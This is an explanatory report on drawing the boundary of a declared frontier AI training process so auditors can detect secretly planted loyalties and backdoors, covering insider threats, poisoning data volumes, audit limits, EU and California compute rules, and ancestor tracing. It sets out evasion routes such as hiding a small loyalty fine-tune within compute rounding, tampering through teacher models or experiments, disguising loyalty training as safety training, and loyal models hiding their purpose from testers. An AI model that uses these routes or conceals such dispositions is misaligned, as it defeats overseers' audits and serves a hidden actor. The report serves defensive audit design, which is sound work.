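# Which runs and checkpoints belong in a declared frontier AI training process

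## How a frontier model is made from many runs, and why a declaration needs a boundary

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the best of its time. Its developer ships a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. During training, a program sets the weights by giving the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the wanted output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference, hundreds of thousands of times over. Developers don't write the model's behaviour down as rules, and nobody can yet reliably determine it from the finished weights. Anyone checking whether somebody planted a hidden aim in a model therefore has to ask how the developer made it.

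Developers usually make a frontier model through many training runs. A *run* is one execution of a training job, from its starting weights to its last saved weights. During a run, the software saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at particular moments, sometimes with the state of the optimizer (the part of the program that works out how to adjust each weight). Later runs may start from earlier checkpoints, use text generated by other models as training data, or train a model to imitate another model's answers. A run or checkpoint is an *ancestor* of the released model if its weights, outputs or scores were used to make that model. The *lineage* is the full record of the ancestors and how each one contributed.

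Most developers divide training into stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers. Mid-training continues on a smaller, higher-quality dataset with a large share of maths, code and worked reasoning. Post-training turns the resulting base model into something people can use. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a checking program or another model scores the model's own attempts.

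A *declared training process* is a developer's statement telling an auditor which runs, checkpoints and inputs produced a released model. The auditor can look for tampering in whatever the statement covers but cannot vouch for anything outside it.

### The insider threat

The tampering at issue is the *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition deliberately trained into a model to advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a government, a company or one person. A model with a backdoor, which is a simpler form of tampering, behaves normally until it meets a trigger phrase, then does some fixed harmful thing such as writing insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rate the secret loyalty as the gravest long-term threat, because a capable model could choose when to act and hide its purpose from testers. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and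 agency to scheme on anyone's behalf, but that later models might soon have both. The same method can insert either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, and the difference lies mostly in what the model is able to do with what was inserted.

Outsiders can poison public web pages and hope that a developer collects them, but they cannot control what survives filtering. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so tampering with it generally requires inside access, which also lets an insider study the filters. Banerjee and Aarne worry about both executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, and junior engineers, who handle data, pipelines and weights every day with little visibility. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks company leaders and state actors as the top threats, since senior executives and technical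 leads can reach the training infrastructure directly.

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported researchers' view that an alleged attempt to record inside OpenAI shows the need for tighter limits on what employees can access. Because the allegation concerns eavesdropping, it is evidence that insiders may act against a developer, but not that anyone has altered a training run.

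A small amount of poisoned data may be enough to compromise a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). At about 1,150 tokens each, those documents hold some 287,000 tokens. They calculate that if a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of a 100-trillion-token training set. The calculation extrapolates from simple backdoors in models far below frontier size, and Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could instil a sophisticated loyalty.

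Testing the finished model is a weak safeguard. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned open Qwen-2.5 models to favour a particular party under specific conditions, then tested audits that rely only on a model's answers. Those audits could barely distinguish the loyal models from clean ones. Asking the models outright never exposed a loyalty, even when the auditor knew its broad structure. Monitoring the training data did reveal poisoned examples. The loyalties were narrow and the models were well behind the frontier, so the experiment does not show how well such audits would detect a broad loyalty in a stronger model. It is still a good reason to examine what went into a model as well as its answers.

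### Three levels of defence

Tom Davidson's January 2026 research note for Forethought, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, sorts a company's defences into three levels, each adding one measure to the level below. The attacker may be an insider, an outside hacker, a misaligned AI system or some combination.

- Under Plan C, the company audits the trained model for hidden aims.
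- Under Plan B, it also prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt.
- Under Plan A, it also tracks all the data that goes into training, in a tamper-proof way.

Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C. At that level, an attacker doesn't need to poison the training data, because it is probably easier to fine-tune a loyal copy in private and swap it for the audited model. Better audits can't help, since nobody audits the copy. Plan B prevents this swap but leaves the training data open to poisoning. Forethought treats Plan B as a stopgap that it expects will eventually be insufficient.

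Under Plan A, the company can filter poisoned data out before training, and it can keep the data so that later auditors know where to look. Davidson thought it more likely than not that companies would have Plan A in place by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because capable AI would speed up the engineering. That forecast depends on companies being willing as well as able to adopt Plan A, and their willingness is less certain. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the controls they recommend slow developers down enough to discourage adoption.

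Carrying out Plan A in full assures only the company itself. An *attestation*, a statement by an outside party that the declared process is what happened and that nobody tampered with it, would give others a reason to believe the company. The need is greatest where the people in charge of the checks might themselves benefit from a model's secret loyalty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that US federal agencies have every reason to test for models that favour a vendor or a foreign state, but that executive branch officials have no such reason to test for a model that favours them, and that no independent third party currently does so. The same reasoning applies to a company whose leaders are among the suspects.

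The value of an attestation depends on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, the lowest, the auditor largely takes the company's attestations about its training processes at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor sees samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power, but can still miss undisclosed runs. AAL-3 adds detailed logs with cryptographic provenance, including "proof of training", and can catch major undisclosed runs if the compute accounting is good enough. AAL-4 is meant to catch even fairly small hidden runs by a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

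Their sample conclusion for AAL-3 is that no undisclosed run exceeds "the agreed threshold", which is already a boundary based on size. Plan A also contains a boundary, though a less visible one. The phrase "all the data that goes into training" is clear for one run. But if a second model wrote some of that data, somebody must decide whether the second model's training data counts too, and then whether to include the data behind the models it learned from. A run also has inputs other than data. Even a perfect record of the data used in a run would not reveal that its starting checkpoint was poisoned.

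### Olmo 3 drawn as a graph

The leading companies do not publish their pipelines in enough detail to trace every ancestor of a model, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models and the data, code and intermediate checkpoints behind them. The diagram shows, from top to bottom, how the largest reasoning model, which has 32 billion parameters, was made.

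```
pretraining: 5.5 trillion tokens              about 44.5 days
        |                    |
 mid-training run 1   mid-training run 2      100 billion tokens each
        |                    |
        +----- average ------+                about 1.5 days in all
                 |
long-context run: 100 billion tokens
last 3 checkpoints averaged                   about 1 day
                 |
supervised fine-tuning: 4 learning rates
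2 checkpoints averaged                        about 2 days
                 |
preference tuning: sweep of learning rates    18 hours, spread over
                 |                            several days
reinforcement learning: 750 steps             about 5 days
                 |
                 +--> Olmo 3 Think 32B
                 |
reinforcement learning: on to step 2,300      21 more days
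                 |
                 +--> Olmo 3.1 Think 32B
```

The stages through the long-context run, which taught the model to handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens, took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The two mid-training runs differed only in their random seed. The team averaged them because the average scored higher on a group of maths tests, with 69.7 against 66.8 and 65.4 for the individual runs. In fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) side by side and blended two of the resulting checkpoints.

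Pretraining and preference tuning differed even more in compute than in elapsed days. Pretraining ran on 512 graphics processors for 9.5 days and on 1,024 for another 35, or about 40,700 processor-days. One preference-tuning run used 64 processors for at most 18 hours, or 48 processor-days, about a thousandth as much. A boundary drawn by compute alone could leave out preference tuning, even though every weight in the released model passed through that stage.

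The diagram also omits most of the runs. To choose the maths data for mid-training, the team compared 25 sources in 80 small test runs. The standard test trained on five billion tokens from the candidate source mixed with five billion tokens of web text. The team then tried the most promising sources of every kind in five rounds of full-length trials, each using 100 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model, so much of what determined the larger model happened in runs that share no weights with it.

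Some saved files mattered much less. During pretraining, the team averaged four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart to gauge progress, because a proper test of the unfinished model would have cost too much. No later run started from that average, but a list of every file the training cluster wrote would still include it.

### How one run influences another

Influence passes between runs along six kinds of link, and Olmo 3 has an example of each.

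| Link | What passes | Example in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A whole checkpoint, as the next run's point of departure | The long-context run starts from the averaged mid-training checkpoint |
| Averaged weights | A share of each of several checkpoints | Two mid-training runs become one model |
| Teacher signal | Another model's scores or output probabilities, supplied while training goes on | Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores chat answers from 0 to 1 in reinforcement learning |
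| Generated data | Text that another model wrote | The models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote reasoning for the fine-tuning set |
| Selection among candidates | A choice of which checkpoint, dataset or setting survives | The team compared checkpoints on benchmarks and by informal questioning |
| Lessons learnt by people | A finding that changes the recipe | A test run led the team to strip chat markup from the mid-training data |

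The links differ greatly in how much information they can carry. A starting checkpoint passes on everything its weights encode, including hidden dispositions. Generated text carries less per token but can run to billions of tokens. A choice among *N* finished candidates carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so picking one of four checkpoints contributes at most two bits. Two bits are too few to specify a loyalty but enough to select the one candidate in four that somebody has already tampered with. A record of a selection is therefore of little use without a record of the candidates.

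Lessons from earlier runs are the hardest link to identify. In the chat-markup case, the team found that training on the special markers that delimit a conversation made the base model emit them in its answers, and its score on a standard maths test fell from 49.43 to 0. The team kept neither weights nor text from that experiment. It affected the final model only through what the researchers decided to do next, and an auditor can examine that decision directly in the final dataset.

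Other links between runs come from routine data filtering. Before reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model, the team had that model attempt each problem eight times and dropped the problems it solved more than 62.5 per cent of the time. The larger model's run then reused the filtered set. The smaller model's results therefore helped determine which problems the larger one trained on, even though no text or weights moved from one to the other in this step.

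Several of the models that wrote data for Olmo 3 came from other companies. Ettinger and colleagues can record which model wrote which part of the data, but they cannot supply that model's own lineage. A frontier developer may have the opposite problem, because its most influential teacher models are its own and it has commercial reasons to keep them secret.

### An example model

Olmo 3 is small and unusually open, so this report compares boundaries using a hypothetical model closer to current practice. The hypothetical model has one trillion parameters, about thirty times as many as the largest Olmo 3. Its developer made it as follows.

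1. One pretraining run produced a base model.
2. Two mid-training branches started from that base, and the developer averaged them.
3. Ten specialist teachers, for subjects such as maths, coding and law, started from the averaged checkpoint. The developer released none of them.
4. One larger teacher, also unreleased, came from a separate pretraining effort.
5. One final distillation run started from the averaged checkpoint and trained it to imitate all eleven teachers. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, and DeepSeek-V4 is a published case with many teachers.
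6. One hotfix, a quick change to correct a fault, followed after release.

The developer also ran 3,000 experiments. Many were *ablations*, runs that change one ingredient to see what difference it makes. The developer discarded nearly all the resulting weights, but 40 of the experiments contributed data to the final training set, such as practice problems that an experimental model had written.

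The example has 16 entries without the experiments and 3,016 with them, if the larger teacher counts as one entry. That teacher's separate pretraining had its own branches, teachers and experiments, so even the higher total depends on where one stops counting.

### Too narrow and too wide

If a declaration covers too few runs, an insider can tamper with the model through the runs it omits. Suppose the developer declares only the five runs in the direct line of weights: pretraining, the two branches, the distillation run and the hotfix. An auditor might verify all five perfectly and truthfully report that nobody tampered with them. An insider could still plant a loyalty by working on the coding teacher, or on one of the forty experiments whose data survived, and the declared distillation run would carry the result into the release.

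Inspecting the data as it enters would not reliably stop this. Banerjee and Aarne point to *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text that has no visible connection with the trait, provided both models descend from the same base. The ten specialists in the example share their base with the student. Davidson recommends that companies treat data generated midway through training with extra caution and admit it only after tracking and vetting its origin.

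Leaving out a teacher model also risks what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. A developer keeps many checkpoints, variants and internal research models, and an audit can clear the most visible of them while missing a riskier one. When the concern is tampering, the danger is greater than the term suggests, because the unexamined model may be helping to train the examined one.

The opposite error is to declare everything. Storage alone can make this impractical. For a complete record of one run, Banerjee and Aarne consider keeping a snapshot at every training step, possibly with the weights before and after the update, the gradients (the computed adjustments), the random seeds and the batch of data. They expect storage to become a major bottleneck. The example model's trillion weights, at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. Olmo 3's pretraining took roughly 690,000 steps of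 about eight million tokens each. Saving the example model's weights once per step over a run of that length would take about 1.4 million terabytes, not counting gradients or records of experiments.

Lighter records, such as a signed fingerprint of each checkpoint and a note of which model wrote each sample, avoid most of that cost, but auditors would still have limited time for each entry. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more. If all of a $1 million budget went on lineage, it would allow $200,000 for each entry on the five-entry list. It would allow about $330 for each entry on the 3,016-entry list, which is enough for an auditor to confirm that a form exists but little more.

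A very broad declaration is also almost certain to be false. Researchers start experiments on impulse, abandon them halfway and forget to record them. If every experiment must be declared, each of these lapses is a breach, and an auditor who finds two hundred missing entries can't tell whether any were left out on purpose.

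## What existing laws and industry guidance count as part of a model's training

Regulators have already had to decide where a model's training starts and stops, because several laws apply only to models that took a great deal of computing power to train. These laws use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, as a rough stand-in for capability. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone applying such a threshold needs a rule for which operations count as training.

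### The European Commission's boundary

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has said it will revise the guidelines when experience requires, but as of May 2026 its publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no version later than that of 18 July 2025.

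In paragraph 23, the Commission concedes that distillation, merging and similar techniques make it difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins, so it takes a broad view. A model's *lifecycle* begins with its large pretraining run. Everything the developer does to the model after that run belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release, and the developer must keep the documentation up to date throughout. Smaller experiments before the large run fall outside the lifecycle.

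This rule is useful for an auditor because it sets no minimum size for the developer's own changes, so a hotfix belongs to the model just as much as a long reinforcement learning run does. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the working paper that preceded the guidelines, instead proposed that a developer's own modification could create a distinct model, with separate documentation, if it used more than a third of the compute at which the relevant legal duties begin. The Commission dropped this proposal, so a developer can't start separate documentation for a model just by training it for longer.

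Paragraphs 118 to 122 set a different boundary for which compute to count. For an ordinary general-purpose model, developers count only the compute that directly contributed to updating the weights. To check a model against the 10²⁵ threshold, they count cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to train any weights the developer averaged, merged or used as a starting point, and the compute used to generate training data that is not public, including rejected samples. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

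The Commission then lists compute that developers need not count:

- training the teacher models used in distillation
- training reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and other auxiliary models
- research that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", including failed experiments in generating data
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
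- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- repeating calculations to save memory.

The lifecycle rule and the counting rule don't cover the same runs. In the example model, the ten specialist teachers started from the developer's own averaged checkpoint, so on a plain reading of paragraph 23 they belong to the same lifecycle as the student. But paragraph 122 exempts their training from the count. The developer must still count the compute the teachers used to generate private training data for the student. The training runs that clearly count are pretraining, the two mid-training branches, the final distillation run and the hotfix. These are the same five runs as in the narrow declaration that an insider could get around by tampering with the coding teacher.

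A teacher model left out of the student's count may still be regulated itself. The Commission treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt from the Act because it stays in-house. The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether using a teacher to train a commercial student is "essential". If it is, the developer would have to provide documentation for the teacher too.

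### When another company changes the model

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger, and because it did not want to discourage companies from modifying small models.

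The guidelines also give a formula that shows how much training this allows. For many dense language models (those that use every parameter for every token), compute is approximately

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. By this formula, pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Suppose the trillion-parameter example model is dense and its developer pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens. The result is 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so another company could train it on nearly ten trillion more tokens before reaching one third.

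If that company neither knew the original figure nor could estimate it, the Commission would instead use a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company would reach that amount after training on about 560 billion tokens, which is still more than five times the length of an Olmo 3 mid-training run. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications met the criterion in 2025 and described it as mainly forward-looking.

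### Narrower and wider counts

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, recommends leaving discarded branches out of a model's training compute because information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". When a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result further, the Forum would count all the compute used to train those models. It has no rule for merged models released without further training or for distillation teachers.

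The Forum would also let a developer report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months, since assessing every variant would be very expensive and provide little extra information. That is reasonable for judging how capable the developer's models are, because the best variant sets the upper limit. It works badly for guarding against tampering, because an insider might prefer to alter a cheaper variant with more users. The Forum mentions wide deployment as a reason for extra reporting but leaves the decision to the developer.

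*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting far more. Its first principle is to count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system, including discarded branches and distillation teachers, because developers can exploit any narrower rule. The paper cites DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that V3 partly learned from.

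They allow two exemptions. The first is for the compute used to produce open resources that a developer obtained for free, partly because records of their origin are often inconsistent and partly because everybody already has the capabilities these resources provide. To stop developers from releasing half-finished components just to avoid counting them, regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months. The second is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable.

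The remaining principles concern how to run such a system. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates, require an itemised report that outsiders can audit, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly. They set two thresholds because a developer can lower one total by raising the other. For example, it can save money by replacing human-written data, which takes no compute, with cheaper machine-written data, which takes a lot. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that basic research is a grey area, and they rely on the itemised report to reveal doubtful cases.

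Casper and colleagues disagree most sharply with the Commission about teacher models. They had praised the Commission's draft for counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exempt the teachers' training. If the aim is to measure capability, Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a student can acquire much of a teacher's ability with a small fraction of the teacher's compute. But counting a frontier teacher in full for every student could push even a tiny distilled model over the threshold.

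### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Among other duties, certain developers must publish a report before they make a new frontier model available to third parties (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises the law's definition of a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on a broad dataset with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The definition has no list of exemptions like the Commission's, and it does not mention teacher models or merged weights.

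Casper and colleagues list New York's 2025 RAISE Act bill among measures that tie duties to development cost or compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written while RAISE was still a bill, compares the two measures. It notes that the New York text required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is a test of responsibility for harm. Neither description includes a rule for counting branches, merges or teachers, so the table below leaves New York out.

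| | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | SB 53 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded branches | Out if only human lessons survive; rejected samples of private synthetic data are in | Out | In | Not mentioned |
| Merged weights | In, with all the training behind them | In if the developer trains the merged model further; otherwise no rule | In | Not mentioned |
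| Distillation teachers | Their training is out; their work generating private data is in | No rule | In, unless free and openly available | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research | Out if only human lessons survive | No rule beyond discarded branches | Grey area, to explain in the itemised report | Not mentioned |
| Reward models | Their training is out | No rule | In, under the general principle | Not mentioned, though reinforcement learning is in |
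| Later changes | In, whatever their size, if the original developer makes them; one-third criterion for other companies | Report only the best variant in each period | In if upstream of the final system; no rule for near-identical models | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications are in |

### The objection to tracing synthetic data

Some in industry wanted the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count altogether. The German parliament's lobby register holds an unsigned response to the 2025 consultation, titled *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. It argues that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection with the data that ends up in the final mixture. It also says that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset, and that isolating the compute behind the portions they do use is "technically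 infeasible".

The Commission kept the requirement but made it easier to meet. Developers count the compute used for all the synthetic data they generated, so they don't have to work out what share of it produced the samples they kept. They can leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public text.

The objection is about dividing up compute after the fact, which is harder than labelling each sample, when it is generated, with the model that wrote it. It does not claim that developers can't tell which generated text entered a training run, which would make it impossible to track all training data or seriously audit for tampering. The Allen Institute recorded which models wrote the various parts of Olmo 3's data. An auditor looking for tampering needs those labels and has little use for the compute figure.

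The submission also opposes updating a model's public training summary after every minor fine-tune, arguing that this could discourage safety improvements and expose sensitive information. Elsewhere it argues that a company making a minor modification with very little compute is unlikely to increase risk materially. That may often be true of a model's capabilities, although Casper and colleagues point out that modest further development can substantially alter a highly capable model. But it is not safe to assume that such a small modification won't change whom the model serves.

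### How a small change disappears in the total

The Commission asks developers for an estimate they believe is accurate within 30 per cent. The AI Office's draft presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent, and the Forum recommends the same figure. Either margin is workable for a rough measure of capability, but an estimate within either could leave out entire stages of training. Olmo 3's two mid-training runs and its long-context run used 300 billion tokens in total, after 5.5 trillion in pretraining. For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to tokens, so an estimate that missed all three runs would be only about 5 per cent too low.

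A fine-tune that changes a model's goals could be far smaller. Suppose an insider secretly fine-tunes the example model on ten million tokens. The same formula gives:

```
pretraining               6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13  =  1.8 × 10^26 FLOP
secret fine-tune          6 × 10^12 × 10^7       =  6 × 10^19 FLOP

5 per cent of the total   9 × 10^24 FLOP    =  150,000 such fine-tunes
30 per cent of the total  5.4 × 10^25 FLOP  =  900,000 such fine-tunes
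```

Even a perfect count of compute would not reveal the secret fine-tune, because developers report their compute to the Commission to two significant figures, and the total would round to 1.8 × 10²⁶ with or without it.

Ten million tokens is an assumption, and nobody has shown how much training it would take to give a frontier model a broad loyalty. The 250 documents that planted simple backdoors in much smaller models contained well under a million tokens, and Lamerton and Roger instilled narrow loyalties with fine-tuning alone. If a broad loyalty took ten billion tokens, a thousand times the assumed amount, the secret run would still use only 0.03 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

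A tighter margin wouldn't solve the problem, because an auditor would need a total accurate to about one part in three million to notice the ten-million-token run. One of the Commission's two suggested methods multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. If the chips achieved about 40 per cent of peak speed, an error of one percentage point in that figure alone would change the total by 2.5 per cent.

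A threshold also gives a developer little reason to find every run. The example model used 18 times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so its developer could overlook 94 per cent of that compute and the model would still be above the threshold.

The exemptions are also a problem, because several cover places where an insider could do the most damage. The Commission leaves out the training of reward models, yet someone who alters a reward model decides which behaviour the main model learns to repeat. Evaluations don't change any weights, but their scores can determine which checkpoint a developer keeps. Casper and colleagues exempt safety training for a good reason, since nobody wants to penalise a company for teaching its model to refuse criminal requests. But safety training also teaches a model whose requests to obey, and an insider could easily pass off loyalty training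 as safety training.

The itemised report comes closest of these proposals to what an auditor looking for tampering would need. Each activity would have its own entry, however little compute it used, so a declared fine-tune of ten million tokens would be listed separately, just like the pretraining run. Casper and colleagues suggest that each entry describe the activity and its purpose, justify any exemptions and estimates, and show the calculation and the final cost and compute. But they designed the report to check a total, and their suggested entries do not identify the checkpoint a run started from, the model that generated its data, or the people who could change the run.

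## Four ways to draw the boundary for a tampering audit

A tampering audit needs to cover every run, however small, that could have shaped the model's aims. The table applies four possible rules to the trillion-parameter example.

| Rule | What the developer declares | Runs declared in the example | What an insider could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Runs whose weights continue into the release | 5 | Any teacher, or any experiment that wrote training data |
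| Compute threshold | Runs above a set size | 5, at the threshold worked out below | Small runs of every kind |
| Whole cluster | Every job on the developer's own machines | 3,016 | Work done elsewhere, or one bad run among thousands of harmless ones |
| Ancestors | Every run that contributed weights, data or a teacher signal | 56, plus the larger teacher's own ancestors | An input whose origin nobody recorded |

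The four-way comparison, the counts, the ancestor algorithm and the graded duties at the end are this reference's own reasoning. They draw on published proposals, most of which deal with capability, treaties or scientific fraud rather than insiders at an AI company.

### Declaring only the direct line of weights

The weights rule is the easiest to state and to check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that a developer give the auditor a *training transcript* consisting of the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor can retrain a few short segments and see whether each one ends close to the next checkpoint. Statistical tests that use less compute can cover the rest. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, these tests used about 1.3 per cent of the original training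 compute, not counting any retraining.

Developers would also like this rule because it keeps their teacher models and experiments private. They could argue that anything a teacher contributes must enter the distillation run as text or scores, so an auditor who inspects those inputs closely doesn't need to know where they came from.

That argument is weak because inspection can miss tampering. In experiments described by Banerjee and Aarne, a language model acting as judge failed to filter out poisoned samples even when it had exact details of how the poisoning method worked and what behaviour it produced. In other work they cite, a model acquired both a trigger and a harmful behaviour although neither appeared in its training data. Retraining segments doesn't solve the problem, since Choi and colleagues say that their methods cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or other small additions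 of data. If the auditor can't judge an input by reading it, its origin matters, and the weights rule doesn't take origin into account.

### Declaring runs above a compute threshold

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for a threshold. It examines how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, and would limit declarations to "large-scale" compute use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Chips are easier to account for than electricity, which has many other uses, or than data and algorithms, which take up very little space. A high threshold also keeps inspectors away from small clusters and consumer hardware, which limits government overreach.

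A threshold also has a built-in check for omissions, which a list of ancestors lacks. If the declared runs add up to much less computation than the developer's chips could have done, something large is missing.

To apply the rule to the example, suppose that "large-scale" means 2,000 chips for two months. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of it, together they perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run sizes below are assumptions, and the compute figures are 6 × *P* × *D*.

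| Run in the example | Assumed size | Compute (FLOP) | Declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger teacher | Bigger than the example model | Over 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Pretraining | 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Each mid-training branch | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Final distillation | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Each specialist teacher | 50 billion tokens | 3 × 10²³ | No |
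| Typical experiment | 7 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | No |
| Hotfix | 10 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ | No |

The rule includes five runs, the same ones as the weights rule except that the larger teacher replaces the hotfix. It misses 51 of the 56 runs that an insider could have used: all ten specialist teachers, the hotfix and the forty experiments that produced training data.

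Lowering the threshold to 10²³ FLOP would include the ten specialists. A typical experiment used seven times as much compute as the hotfix, so any threshold low enough to include the hotfix would also include nearly every discarded experiment. The developer would then be declaring almost everything.

Records from a real project show the same problem. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters from the French laboratory Kyutai. The logs exclude the runs for its underlying language model. About 13 per cent of the runs, those above roughly one GPU-month (one graphics processor running for a month), used 89 per cent of the compute. A threshold at that line would look efficient, but it would have left out every fine-tuning run of the main model, the stage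 that taught Moshi to behave like a conversational assistant.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that a rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data falls within their scope, but a rule about 100 per cent might not, because someone could break it with a small amount of compute. That may be acceptable for a treaty on dangerous capabilities. But a tampering audit has to cover 100 per cent of the data, so a compute threshold is better used to check for large missing runs than to draw the boundary.

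### Logging everything on the cluster

Whole-cluster logging removes the developer's discretion because the cluster's software records every run automatically. Under any narrower rule, somebody has to decide that a run doesn't matter, and that person could be the insider. Logging everything also keeps evidence that may only become relevant after an incident. Brundage and colleagues include tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure in AAL-4, their highest level of assurance.

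Recording that a run took place is feasible and need not slow anyone down. Kyutai kept detailed logs of its Moshi runs over a nine-month project, including 1,472 that failed. Those logs were not designed to resist tampering by an insider, though, and a frontier company runs far more jobs.

The log is difficult to use as a declaration. A list of 3,016 jobs doesn't show which ones contributed to the release, so the auditor would still have to trace the links. Handing over the whole list would also expose every abandoned idea, and a competitor could learn a good deal from these about what the developer plans to try next. The log also covers only the company's cluster, so if an insider trained a model on rented machines and copied its output into the company's data store, the log would not record that training.

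### Following the ancestors

The ancestor rule starts from the release and works backwards. It extends the upstream count that Casper and colleagues recommend, recording each link where they wanted a total. As an algorithm, the rule looks like this:

```
put the run that produced the released weights on the list

while the list holds a run not yet followed:
    take that run
    if a stopping condition applies:
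        record the condition and the evidence for it
    otherwise:
        find every input that carried
            weights:         starting or averaged checkpoints
            data:            text that a model wrote
            teacher signal:  answers, probabilities or scores
        record each link
        add the run behind each input, unless already listed
    mark the run as followed
```

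In the example, tracing the release back gives the five runs of the weights rule: the hotfix, the distillation run, the two averaged branches and the pretraining run. The distillation run's teacher signals add the ten specialists and the larger teacher, making 16, and its training data adds the forty experiments, making 56. Tracing the specialists adds no more runs because they started from the averaged checkpoint, whose branches are already on the list. The count assumes that tracing the forty experiments also adds none, and that no other model scored or filtered the data.

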